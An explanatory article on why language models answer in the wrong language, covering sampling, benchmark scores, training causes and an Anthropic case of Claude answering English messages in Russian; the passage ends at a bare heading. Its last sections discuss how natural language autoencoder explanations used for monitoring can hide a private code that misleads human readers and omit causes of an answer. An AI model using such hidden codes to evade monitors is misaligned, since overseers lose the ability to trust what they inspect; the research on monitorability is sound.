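# Which language an AI model answers in, and what this means for monitoring and user safety

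## How does a model come to answer in one language and not another?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People write to these assistants in many languages and usually get a reply in the language of the question. But sometimes a person asks in Japanese and gets an essay in English, or a Chinese answer switches to German in the middle of a sentence. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of such replies. It uses the term "language confusion" to mark the behavior as an error and to distinguish it from code-switching, in which bilingual people alternate between languages on purpose.

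### A menu for the buttons, none for the reply

The language menu in a chat assistant mostly changes the interface. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists eleven interface languages and says that Claude will converse in whatever language the user writes. Only Claude's voice mode has a separate setting for the spoken language. ChatGPT has a similar menu, which defaults to the language of the browser or phone, according to OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*.

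Anthropic's *Multilingual support* explains that Claude infers the response language from the conversation. It advises developers who need a fixed language to put a sentence such as "Always respond in French" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. This sentence becomes part of the text the model continues, which makes French far more likely, but the model can still answer in other languages.

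### From scores to words

A model writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which it uses for all languages. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) counted 248,044 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. The related Qwen3.5 covers 201 languages and dialects with a vocabulary of roughly that size, according to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*. So whenever a model picks its next token, French, Korean and English tokens are all candidates.

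Tokens also have no language labels, and some words, such as "table" and "question", are spelled the same in English and French. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used lists of 75 words per language, and about 15 of the French words had the same spelling in English.

To get from the text so far to the next token, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

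new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part does a further calculation on the token's own numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry. Researchers can also apply this kind of step to a middle layer to see which words that layer would produce, a method known as the logit lens. In Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model trained mostly on English, Nie and colleagues found that tokens of the requested language overtook English ones only in the last few layers.

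A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an invented case with only two candidates, the French "mais" has a score of 4 and the English "but" has a score of 1. The powers are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the French token gets a probability of about 95% and the English one about 5%. If the English score rises to 3, English would turn up about 27% of the time, even though French still has the higher score.

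A token other than the most likely one can turn up because the software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. OpenAI (2024) described its models this way after a bug made ChatGPT select slightly wrong numbers, and therefore wrong tokens, which made its replies nonsense. The software could instead take the most likely token every time, but this tends to produce repetitive, poor text.

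Two settings control how likely the draw is to pick a lower-scoring token. One is temperature, a number by which the software divides all scores before the softmax. In the invented case with scores of 4 and 3, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the English token's chance from 27% to 12%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 38%. The other is the threshold in nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that threshold, say 75%, and drops the rest before the draw.

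Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which a model continues the text "the quick brown" and the candidates include "fox", "dog", "cube" and the Chinese word for fox. At a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 75%, the Chinese word is in the set the model picks from and has a 16% chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 0.5, it is no longer in the set, so the model cannot choose it.

Chance in the random draw explains only some of the stray English words. Marchisio and colleagues varied the temperature of Command R, a 2024 model from the company Cohere, on prompts in six languages with non-Latin scripts. At a temperature of 1, about 87% of the replies they checked were free of stray English words. At zero, the figure was 97%. The software always takes the highest-scoring token at zero, so in the remaining 3% the English word must have had the top score.

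If language really rests on these scores, then changing the scores should change the language. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, tried this on Llama 3 8B by adding a constant to the score of every token in the target language's script, with no retraining. The task was to summarize news articles. With a prompt that named the language and no boost, 27% of the Korean summaries and 6% of the Arabic ones came out in the wrong language; with the boost, 10% and none. In the invented case above, adding 2 to the French score would restore the gap of 3 and with it the 95%. The constant also cancels out between any two boosted tokens:

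e^(a + c) / e^(b + c) = e^a / e^b

The boost therefore shifts the odds between languages and leaves the odds between one Korean word and another as they were.

The method sorts tokens by their characters, which is a weakness when two languages share an alphabet. With an ordinary French prompt and no boost, the character check marked only 0.24% of tokens as wrong, but language identification software classified 41% of the same replies as being in the wrong language.

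### Many small choices

After the software draws a token, it adds the token to the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the longer text. The output language, meaning the language or languages of the finished reply, results from hundreds or thousands of these draws.

A small chance of switching language at each token becomes a much larger chance over a long reply. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the chance is 1 in 100,000 at each token, independently of the others. The probability of completing a 1,000-token reply without a switch is then 0.99999^1000, or about 99%, so about one such reply in a hundred would contain a switch. The same content can also take more tokens in one language than in another. On the word lists in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, the larger Llama 3.1 needed 1.39 tokens per English word and 2.03 per French word, about 46% more.

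In practice, the chance of switching languages varies from token to token, and these chances are not independent. In 15 Chinese replies from Command R, totalling 1,500 tokens, Marchisio and colleagues found nine switches to English. They computed the entropy at each step, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate tokens. It averaged 1.23 at the switches and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine cases are few, but the pattern makes sense, because a token from another language is more likely to be chosen when many continuations are about equally good than when one is nearly certain.

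The draws also depend on each other, since an English word makes further English more likely. Researchers call the first token in the wrong language the confusion point. To test how much it affects the rest of the reply, Nie and colleagues replaced that one token in each faulty reply from Llama 3 8B with the token chosen by a related model that had received extra training in many languages, then let Llama 3 continue. The share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages. Almost a third of replies still had at least one line in the wrong language, so the first wrong token was not the only cause of the pull toward English.

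### What goes wrong

The most obvious error is a whole reply in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3 70B answered a Japanese request for a short article on rowing exercise with an English article titled "The Effects of Rowing Exercise: A Comprehensive Review".

A reply can also start in the correct language and switch midway. When Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, was asked in Chinese what oil is used for, it began a list in Chinese, switched to German at the words for "various cooking techniques" and stayed in German. English speakers see this too. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reproduces an answer from its coding assistant Codex that explains a piece of software in English and then gives its final advice in Korean. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that restricts which tokens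 a model can choose so that the output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on. OpenAI estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

A model can also switch languages for just a single word. When Command R wrote Korean teaching material on digital citizenship for primary schools, it put the English word "would" in the middle of an otherwise Korean sentence.

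Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the answer, and the two can be in different languages. For example, a model may be asked a question in Korean, reason in English, and answer in Korean. Most earlier research scored only the reply as a whole. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures the trace and the answer separately, because a model can use the requested language in one but not the other.

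All of these are errors of form, and the answers may still be correct. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, added distracting Hindi text to factual questions and found that Llama 3.1 8B often replied in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Exact-match scoring counted these replies as wrong. The researchers checked 148 of these replies by hand, all to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi text, and found that 120 were still correct in meaning.

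### Switching that people want

A reply can correctly be in a different language from the prompt, depending on which language the person asked for or would expect. If someone pastes in an English report and ends with "Reply in Turkish", an English reply would be a mistake. Under Anthropic's sample instruction, a customer who asks in English how to reset a password gets an answer in French because the developer wanted French.

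Single words are harder to judge. Japanese writers routinely write "AI" in Latin letters, so Marchisio and colleagues counted only English words that do not normally occur in text of the target language, and excluded capitalized ones, which are often names or acronyms. *TLPO* (2026), which presents a training method to reduce language confusion, reports its experiments under two rules. One treats English words in a non-English reply as neutral and the other treats any unrequested English as confusion, so a model can score better or worse depending on the rule.

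*OLA* (2026) studies conversations in which the user's message mixes languages and nothing states which one the reply should use, so the model has to infer it from context. Language identification software can identify the language of the reply, but in these conversations it cannot determine whether that language was the right one.

### Who reads the reply

Before or after a reply reaches the user, an output classifier and a human reviewer may also check it. The classifier is a separate model that labels the reply safe or unsafe, often before anyone sees it, so it must be able to tell harmful content from harmless in the reply's language. The reviewer checks a sample of conversations or those a classifier has flagged, and needs to read the language or have a translation good enough to judge by. The user needs to understand the reply well enough to act on it and to notice if something in it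 is wrong.

These needs can conflict. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) points out that a reply in the wrong language leaves the request unanswered in practice, since the person may understand only part of it or none of it. An English reply may be easiest for an English-speaking reviewer to check but useless to a user who reads only Thai.

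## How often do models answer in the wrong language?

How often models answer in the wrong language depends mostly on what the person writes. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations that stayed in one language, they answered in that language at least 98% of the time. *OLA* tested Gemini 3 Pro on English questions containing a few Korean nouns, and it answered in English only 22% of the time.

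### Scoring a reply

The usual yardstick is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues published in 2024 and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* used again in 2026. It starts with lines. A program splits the reply at its line breaks and passes each line to fastText, a small and fast language identification tool. The reply passes only if every line is in the expected language:

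line-level pass rate = replies with no wrong-language line / all replies

The word-level check then looks for stray words, but only in replies that passed the line check:

word-level pass rate = replies with no wrong line and no wrong word / replies with no wrong line

Suppose a model answers 100 Arabic prompts, and 20 of the replies contain at least one English line. The line-level pass rate is 80%. If 4 of the other 80 replies contain a stray English word, the word-level pass rate is 76/80, or 95%. The product of the two rates, 76%, is the share of replies entirely in Arabic.

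The benchmark also has a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two rates. Here it is 2 × 80 × 95 / (80 + 95), or about 87%, which is well above the share of clean replies. The combined score is useful in extreme cases. If a model answers 99 of the 100 prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic, its word-level rate is 100%, but its combined score is about 2%.

Under these rules, a ten-line reply with one English line fails just as an essay entirely in English does. This affects some tasks more than others. When Llama 3 70B was prompted in English to reply in another language, only 30% of its replies passed, although 53% of lines were in the right language. When the prompt was already in the target language, 46% of replies passed and 47% of lines were in the right language, so most of the failed replies were probably entirely in the wrong language.

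### The models of 2023 and 2024

Marchisio and colleagues covered 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one of these languages and expects a reply in the same language. In another 4,500, the user writes in English and asks for a reply in one of the other 14. A third of these are complex prompts, with a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 to 18 for the rest. Replies were limited to 100 tokens and generated at a low temperature of 0.3.

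The table gives the line-level pass rates in percent. The last column is the complex part of the column before it.

| Model | Same language as the prompt | English prompt, other language requested | Complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
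| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 98.9 | 93.1 | 81.7 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. Llama 3 70B passed on 98% of Spanish prompts, 31% of German ones and none of the Korean ones. Llama 3.1, released later the same year, passed on every Korean prompt, so the worst same-language results are weak evidence about models in use today. Single stray words were less of a problem. In the six languages with non-Latin scripts, every model except Mixtral had a same-language word-level rate of at least 93%.

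The researchers suspected that Llama answered in the wrong language because of the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. On Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese prompts, the base version of Llama 2 70B passed 98.5% of the time, while the assistant version passed 6% of the time. With Command R, the assistant version did better than the base model, passing nearly 100% of the time compared with 86%.

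The researchers then trained the Command R base model themselves. Before this training, it answered in the right language 86% of the time across all 15 languages. Training on English example answers lowered this to 78%, and further training on English preferences, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, lowered it to 74%. When a tenth of the example answers were in other languages, the rate rose to 98%.

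The same training led to more stray words. The word-level rate fell from 98.7% in the base model to 95.5% after the multilingual examples, and to 93.4% after multilingual preference training. Putting five sample questions and answers in the prompt worked better on both measures, bringing the base model to 99% on lines and 100% on words without further training. But adding a single sample to the prompt of the finished Command R cut its same-language line rate from 99% to 68%.

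Complex prompts lowered every model's score. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to complexity rather than length, because they found no clear pattern when they sorted these prompts by length. That is true of Command R and Command R+, but GPT-4 passed on 89% of the shortest third of the prompts and 72% of the longest third. The position of the language instruction also mattered, at least for Command R, which passed about 86% of the time when a separate sentence such as "Reply in French" came at the start or end of the prompt, and 69% when the request was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

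Raising Command R's temperature from 0 to 1 added many stray English words to its replies, as described above, but lowered its same-language line rate only from 98.8% to 96.8%. So random sampling explains few of the replies written entirely in English.

### Newer models and less common languages

Kim and colleagues' near-perfect rates for one-language conversations come from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, which all have plenty of training text. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) looked at translated competition mathematics in 11 languages, including Swahili. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered Swahili problems in Swahili only about half the time. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking always answered in the language of the problem. The larger of OpenAI's two open models mostly did so, and the smaller was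 inconsistent.

This test is narrow, since a mathematical answer may contain few words. Still, it suggests that smaller models, at least, can score very well on average across major languages while answering speakers of a less common language in the wrong language half the time.

### Prompts that mix two languages

People who mix languages in a message to an assistant seldom say which language they want the reply in. *OLA* found an explicit request for an output language in only 45 of 335 real Korean–English conversations.

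A January 2026 benchmark tests whether a model can infer which language the user expects. One part has 537 questions in which the grammar is English and some nouns are Korean, or the reverse. For example, an English speaker might ask why they should do a warm-up set before the main exercise, with "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. The model should reply in the language that supplies the grammar. The other part has 1,110 prompts with an instruction in one language and a text in the other. A summary should be in the language of the instruction, but an edited draft should stay in its original language.

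Six native speakers, three of each language, said which language they would expect the reply to be in, and the researchers kept only prompts on which at least two agreed. For more than 90% of the prompts in each part, the annotators said that a reply in the wrong language would make them ask again or name the language next time. This suggests that the test measures a practical problem for users as well as a preference, although GPT-4o wrote the mixed questions and real ones may be messier.

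All five models almost always answered in Korean when the grammar was Korean. When it was English, the share of replies in English was:

- 22% for Gemini 3 Pro
- 24% for GPT-5.1
- 52% for EXAONE 4
- 57% for OLMo 3.1
- 75% for Qwen 2.5

These figures are two to four points lower in another table in the paper. On the prompts with a separate text, the models passed 58% to 68% of the time overall.

In these errors, the models switch away from English, the opposite of what Llama 2 and 3 did. The errors also occur with languages other than Korean. GPT-5.1 answered in English only 9% of the time when an English question contained Chinese nouns, and 17% when it contained Indonesian nouns, though no native speakers checked what people would expect in these two languages. The models were able to write in English, since all five nearly always used the right language when the prompt named it.

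The choice of reply language seems to depend on surface features of the prompt. Models were more likely to reply in Korean the more Korean letters a question contained. The language of the last word also had a clear effect, but the language of the first word had none. Asking the models to choose a language before answering often led to more replies in the wrong language. On average, more than 92% of replies matched the chosen language, so the errors usually came from the choice itself. Stating the language rule in the system prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 22% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75% to 26%. Training OLMo on about 1,000 pairs of right and wrong replies raised its accuracy from 57% to 66%.

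*OLA* also counted words and letters from languages unrelated to the conversation, such as Russian in an otherwise Korean reply. With Korean grammar, an average of 5.4% of replies had such a lapse at the sentence level and 2.5% at the character level. Later training again made this worse. Stray characters appeared in 0.2% of replies from OLMo's base model and 10% of those from the finished model.

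### Changing language partway through

Kim and colleagues tested conversations in which each message was in a single language, but the last was in a different language from the rest. They translated 182 English conversations of 3 to 19 turns into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then replaced the final question with the one from another version. The table shows the percentage of replies that were in the language of that question.

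| Model | English, then another language | Another language, then English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

When a person who had been writing to Claude Opus 4.5 in Spanish asked something in English, the model nearly always answered in Spanish. It also followed a change from Spanish to Arabic 81% of the time but from Arabic to Spanish only 19% of the time, so it was not simply avoiding English. Gemini 3 Pro switched to English in 82% of the short conversations and 61% of the long ones.

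When the researchers added the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message," the rates for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ changed by about one point or less. The instruction in *OLA*, which models followed almost perfectly, named a language, whereas here the model still had to work out which one was meant.

It is unclear how many of these replies are errors. Someone who has chatted in Spanish for ten turns may paste an English question and still want an answer in Spanish, and Kim and colleagues did not ask users what they preferred. They describe keeping to the conversation's language and switching to the latest question's language as different policies. The earlier turns in their test were also prepared translations rather than the model's own replies. A good score on one test does not carry over to another. GPT-5 answered in English 95% of the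 time when a wholly English question followed a conversation in another language, while the closely related GPT-5.1 failed on three out of four English questions containing Korean nouns.

### What the detectors miss

These studies define a "pass" differently. Marchisio and colleagues fail a reply if even one line is in the wrong language. *OLA* classifies each sentence and uses the majority language, and Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the main language. A mostly Korean reply with one English paragraph could fail the first test and pass the other two.

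The choice of how to count English words makes an even larger difference. *TLPO* tested four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Its lenient rule ignores English words, so even a reply entirely in English would pass. Under that rule, 96.7% of replies passed, compared with 63.3% under the strict rule.

The software makes mistakes of its own, and they push the rates in different directions:

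- **Short texts.** A few words give a classifier little to go on, so the Language Confusion Benchmark skips lines of four words or fewer. A short English heading in a French reply goes unnoticed, which makes the pass rate too high.
- **Related languages.** Indonesian had the lowest same-language score for all eight models that averaged about 99%, at 92% to 97%. One possible reason is that written Indonesian and Malay are very similar and fastText confused them. If so, some of these failures were correct replies.
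- **Romanized writing.** Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. A detector that goes by script would count a reply in that style as foreign, even if it matches what the user wrote.
- **Mixed text.** For languages in the Latin script, the word-level check looks only for characters from other scripts. An English "would" in a Spanish sentence passes, while the same word in a Korean sentence fails.

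An advantage of checking only the script is that it works on very short answers. When Marwah and colleagues added a distracting Hindi sentence to English questions, Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58% of its answers, while four other small models each did so in at most 1.2%.

Scores on English prompts give a rough idea of how often the language detector wrongly flags an answer. A model is unlikely to answer an English question in another language, yet the 12 models from 2024 scored between 98.5% and 100% on these prompts. If most of those failures were detector errors, differences of a few tenths of a point between the best models are meaningless.

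The benchmark also leaves out much of what people use assistants for. Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that ask for code, equations, lists or one-word answers, because language identification is unreliable on such answers. They also cut replies off at 100 tokens, so the benchmark misses any language switch after that point.

For these reasons, a benchmark score doesn't show the share of everyday conversations in which a model answers in the wrong language. Developers can measure that more directly from their own traffic, as OpenAI did for the Codex bug, but its estimate covers only one fault in one product.

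## What in training and in the prompt makes a model fall back on English or slip into another language?

A model can answer in the wrong language because it defaults to one that dominated its training text or because it wrongly infers the user's language. Llama 3 answered many Japanese, Korean and German requests in English, the dominant language in its training text. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, apparently because something in the message marked the writer as a Russian speaker. Researchers have tested some of the causes in controlled experiments, but for others there are only correlations or conjectures.

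### English in the pretraining text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to continue text from a huge collection. Nie and colleagues describe this stage as background to language confusion, since early models were trained mostly on English text. This imbalance could matter because a model that has seen far more English may give English tokens higher scores when its prediction is uncertain.

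Base models, which have only been through pretraining, mostly don't answer in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues found that in both Llama 2 and Llama 3, the assistant version did so far more often than the base version. The two versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the share of English in the pretraining data cannot explain the difference.

Base models tend to continue in the language of the prompt. This helps when a user asks a question in Korean and wants a Korean answer, but not when the user asks in English for a Korean answer. Command R's base model replied in the requested language only 1% of the time when the request was in English and the requested language was not. Adding five sample exchanges to the prompt raised this to 95%, so the model was able to write those languages.

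The evidence on pretraining is correlational. None of these studies pretrained the same model several times with different shares of English and then gave every copy the same further training, which would test the effect directly. The share of English may still determine which language a model falls back on once later training has weakened its tendency to answer in the prompt's language.

### Example answers and preference pairs

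The evidence on later training is experimental and much stronger. As described above, training on English-only examples and preferences made Command R answer in the wrong language more often, and including a small share of multilingual examples nearly eliminated the problem. The same English-only training also made the model better at answering in another language when an English prompt asked for it. It obeyed 1% of these requests before the training, 78% after the example answers, and 86% after the preference pairs. English data taught the model to follow instructions, including instructions about language, but weakened its habit of answering in the language of the prompt.

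Nie and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama 3 8B supports this. The version with extra multilingual instruction training kept every line in the right language in 96.8% of replies, compared with 36.5% for the standard assistant. For Hindi, the rates were 97% and 8%.

*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) tested how the language of the training data affects the language of models' output on reasoning tasks. Less than 1% of the output was in the target language after fine-tuning on English data, compared with more than 70% after fine-tuning on translated data. The gap appeared in both models and all three languages in the study. After fine-tuning on mixed data, the target language made up 10–13% of the output on the easiest problems and only 1–2% on medium ones. According to the study, this drop doesn't prove that difficulty was the cause, because the share also depends on how many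 of the terms in an answer can be translated.

Later training can also push a model away from English. *OLA* compared base models with their finished versions on prompts that mix Korean and English. Training on example answers and preferences moved the models toward Korean replies, even where people would expect English. Models that went through a further stage, which rewards answers a program can check, moved partway back toward English. *OLA* conjectures that this stage favors English because the models get more answers right in it. It also suspects, but did not check, that the training data contained too many mixed-language prompts with non-English replies.

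The rate of stray letters in OLMo's Korean replies, mentioned above, rose to 1.9% after training on example answers, 7.8% after preference training, and 10% after the final stage, which used checkable answers. Russian letters were the most common, although the prompts contained only Korean and English. This looks like neither a default to English nor a guess about the user. Because the training stages of these released models differ in more than one respect, comparing the models cannot establish which part of the training caused the rise.

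*OLA*'s training experiment is better evidence that preferences affect the choice of language. Its roughly 1,000 preference pairs covered only Korean and English, but training on them also raised the share of English replies to English questions with Chinese nouns from 32% to 49%. But on prompts with an English instruction and a Korean text, the pass rate fell from 48% to 44%.

Much multilingual training data comes from translation. In Marchisio and colleagues' experiment, most of the non-English examples came from machine-translated English datasets, which worked well for them. But if a developer translates the question and forgets to translate the answer, the pair trains the model to reply in a different language from the prompt.

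### Further training on a second language

Developers often build a model for a language such as Korean by continuing to pretrain an English-based model on Korean text. *OLA* cites correlational evidence from two earlier studies, by Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Yoo and colleagues (2025), that such models switch languages mid-reply more often than others.

*OLA* also reports that Qwen 2.5 switched languages mid-reply more than the other models it tested. But it describes Qwen 2.5 as one of the most multilingual models, not as an English model with a second language added, so this result tells us little about whether adding a language causes switching. The multilingual version of Llama 3 8B shows that further training doesn't have to lead to switching. It was trained on instructions and answers rather than plain text, which might explain the better result, but nobody has compared the two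 kinds of data on the same model.

### Cues in the prompt

Experiments show that text in another language can change the language of the reply. In the studies described above, Korean nouns in an English question, an irrelevant Hindi sentence and earlier turns in Spanish all had this effect. Sample exchanges can have it too. Command R answered in the wrong language more often when given a single example in a different language from the prompt.

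It is less clear which feature of the text matters. *OLA*'s findings about the share of Korean letters and the language of the last word are correlations. If the last word were decisive, moving the instruction from before a text to after it should often change the outcome. When the researchers tried both orders, most prompts where people would expect Korean passed in both, and many where people would expect English failed in both, so the last word can't be the main factor in prompts of this kind.

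How well this carries over to everyday use depends on the cue:

- **Retrieved documents.** An assistant that searches the web adds the results to its prompt. The closest experiments are those with a Hindi distractor or a text in a second language, which make an effect likely. They did not use real search results.
- **English system prompts.** A developer may write the standing instructions in English for a product whose users write Thai. None of these studies changed the language of the system prompt and kept its content the same, so an effect is conjectural. The content certainly matters. With *OLA*'s language rule and four examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave English replies to 99% of the English questions with Korean nouns, and Qwen 2.5 to 3%.
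- **Program code.** Most code uses English keywords and Latin letters, so *OLA*'s correlations would predict a pull toward English. This too is conjecture, since the Language Confusion Benchmark leaves out requests for code.
- **Foreign names.** A name or a product can hint at where someone comes from. The nearest evidence is *OLA*'s foreign nouns, but a Russian name in an English sentence is a much weaker signal than several words in Korean script.

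### English messages, Russian answers

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, that earlier versions sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language although the prompt was entirely in English. In one example, the model replied in Russian to someone who wrote at 3 a.m. that they were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, that they felt like dying, and that they wondered who would take care of her.

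To find out why, the researchers examined the model's hidden states with a new tool, which the system card calls an activation oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described the tool in full in May under its current name, natural language autoencoder.

A natural language autoencoder turns a hidden state into text and back. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, receives one hidden state and writes a short English explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and produces a list of numbers that should match the original hidden state.

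Training starts with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which received passages cut off at a random point and described what a model would need to keep track of there to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to recover the hidden state from the summary. Without this preparation, some early runs drifted into garbled text even while the reconstructions improved.

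After that the two copies train together, without any example explanations. The verbalizer's basic reward is higher the closer the reconstruction comes to the original:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original hidden state and ĥ the reconstructed one. The right-hand side takes the difference between each pair of numbers, squares it, adds up the results and puts a minus sign in front. To measure overall quality, the researchers compare the average error with that of a crude method that always answers with the mean hidden state:

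variance explained = 1 − (average error of the autoencoder / average error of the crude method)

If the crude method has an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder 0.15, the score is 70%. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 60–80%.

In the 3 a.m. message, the explanation for the word "next" already included the phrase "the text opens with Russian," and the one for "sitting" described broken English, probably translated from Russian. Both words come before "vodka", and a hidden state contains no information about later words, so "vodka" cannot have prompted these references to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the obvious cue was unnecessary, though the test doesn't show which cue the model did pick up.

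Another method, the sparse autoencoder, gave the same timing. It breaks a hidden state down into components that often correspond to single concepts. A component for Russia, which raises the scores of words such as "Moscow", became active at "next".

The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They generated explanations throughout each conversation and searched them for names of languages. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the model wrote a word in it. The explanations almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool was not just naming languages at random. Because the model switched languages in all five conversations, these examples cannot show how often it represents a foreign language in this way and then answers in English.

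### The faulty training data

Because the other language appeared so early and with so little reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training examples were the cause. They thought someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found data that fit this description.

Suppose a training pair consists of a Russian complaint translated into English and the original Russian reply. Nothing in the prompt asks for Russian, but the translation may keep traces of Russian phrasing or habits. A model that picks up on these traces predicts the reply better. After enough such pairs, it may also answer in Russian when a message originally written in English has similar traces.

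Anthropic's publications differ on how certain this cause is. The paper says the data "corroborated" the hypothesis, whereas *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says the data caused the switching. Neither reports how many faulty pairs there were, or retraining the model without them to see if the switching stopped. The explanation is likely because the data match the behavior well and because, in the experiments, changing the language of the training answers changed the language of the output, but no experiment on Opus 4.6 has confirmed it.

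### How reliable are the explanations?

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. For a text on Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across several tokens. They advise reading the explanations for themes and checking them with other methods.

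Outside tests have given worse results. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Even so, a separate model that received only the explanations correctly answered 79–86% of simple questions about the texts, including questions about their language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training, but in Lek and colleagues' own training runs the rate rose as the reconstructions improved.

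Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation, because an explanation can contain enough information to pick out a hidden state and still describe it wrongly. For example, a verbalizer could always write "Polish" for Russian and "Russian" for Polish. If the reconstructor has learned to swap them back, the score is perfect and every human reader is misled. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out this kind of private code.

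Denamganaï also tested how well a judge model could use the explanations to tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. On a scale where shuffled explanations score 0% and a perfect result scores 100%, the judge scored only 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%. In another test, the question was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could find this information in the hidden states, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. This result matters most for the Russian case, where the question is also why a model gave a certain answer.

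These tests used smaller open models, and the Opus 4.6 finding avoids some of the problems. It depends on a theme that recurs across many tokens, and both the sparse autoencoder and the Russian reply support it. The claim that the model took the message for a translation from Russian is weaker, because it comes only from the explanations, and the verbalizer, which is also a language model, could have added it.

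The verbalizer also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state, so the researchers consider it impractical to run on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. It can help investigate a strange reply that someone has already noticed, but not monitor all of a company's traffic for language switches.

### A default or a wrong guess?

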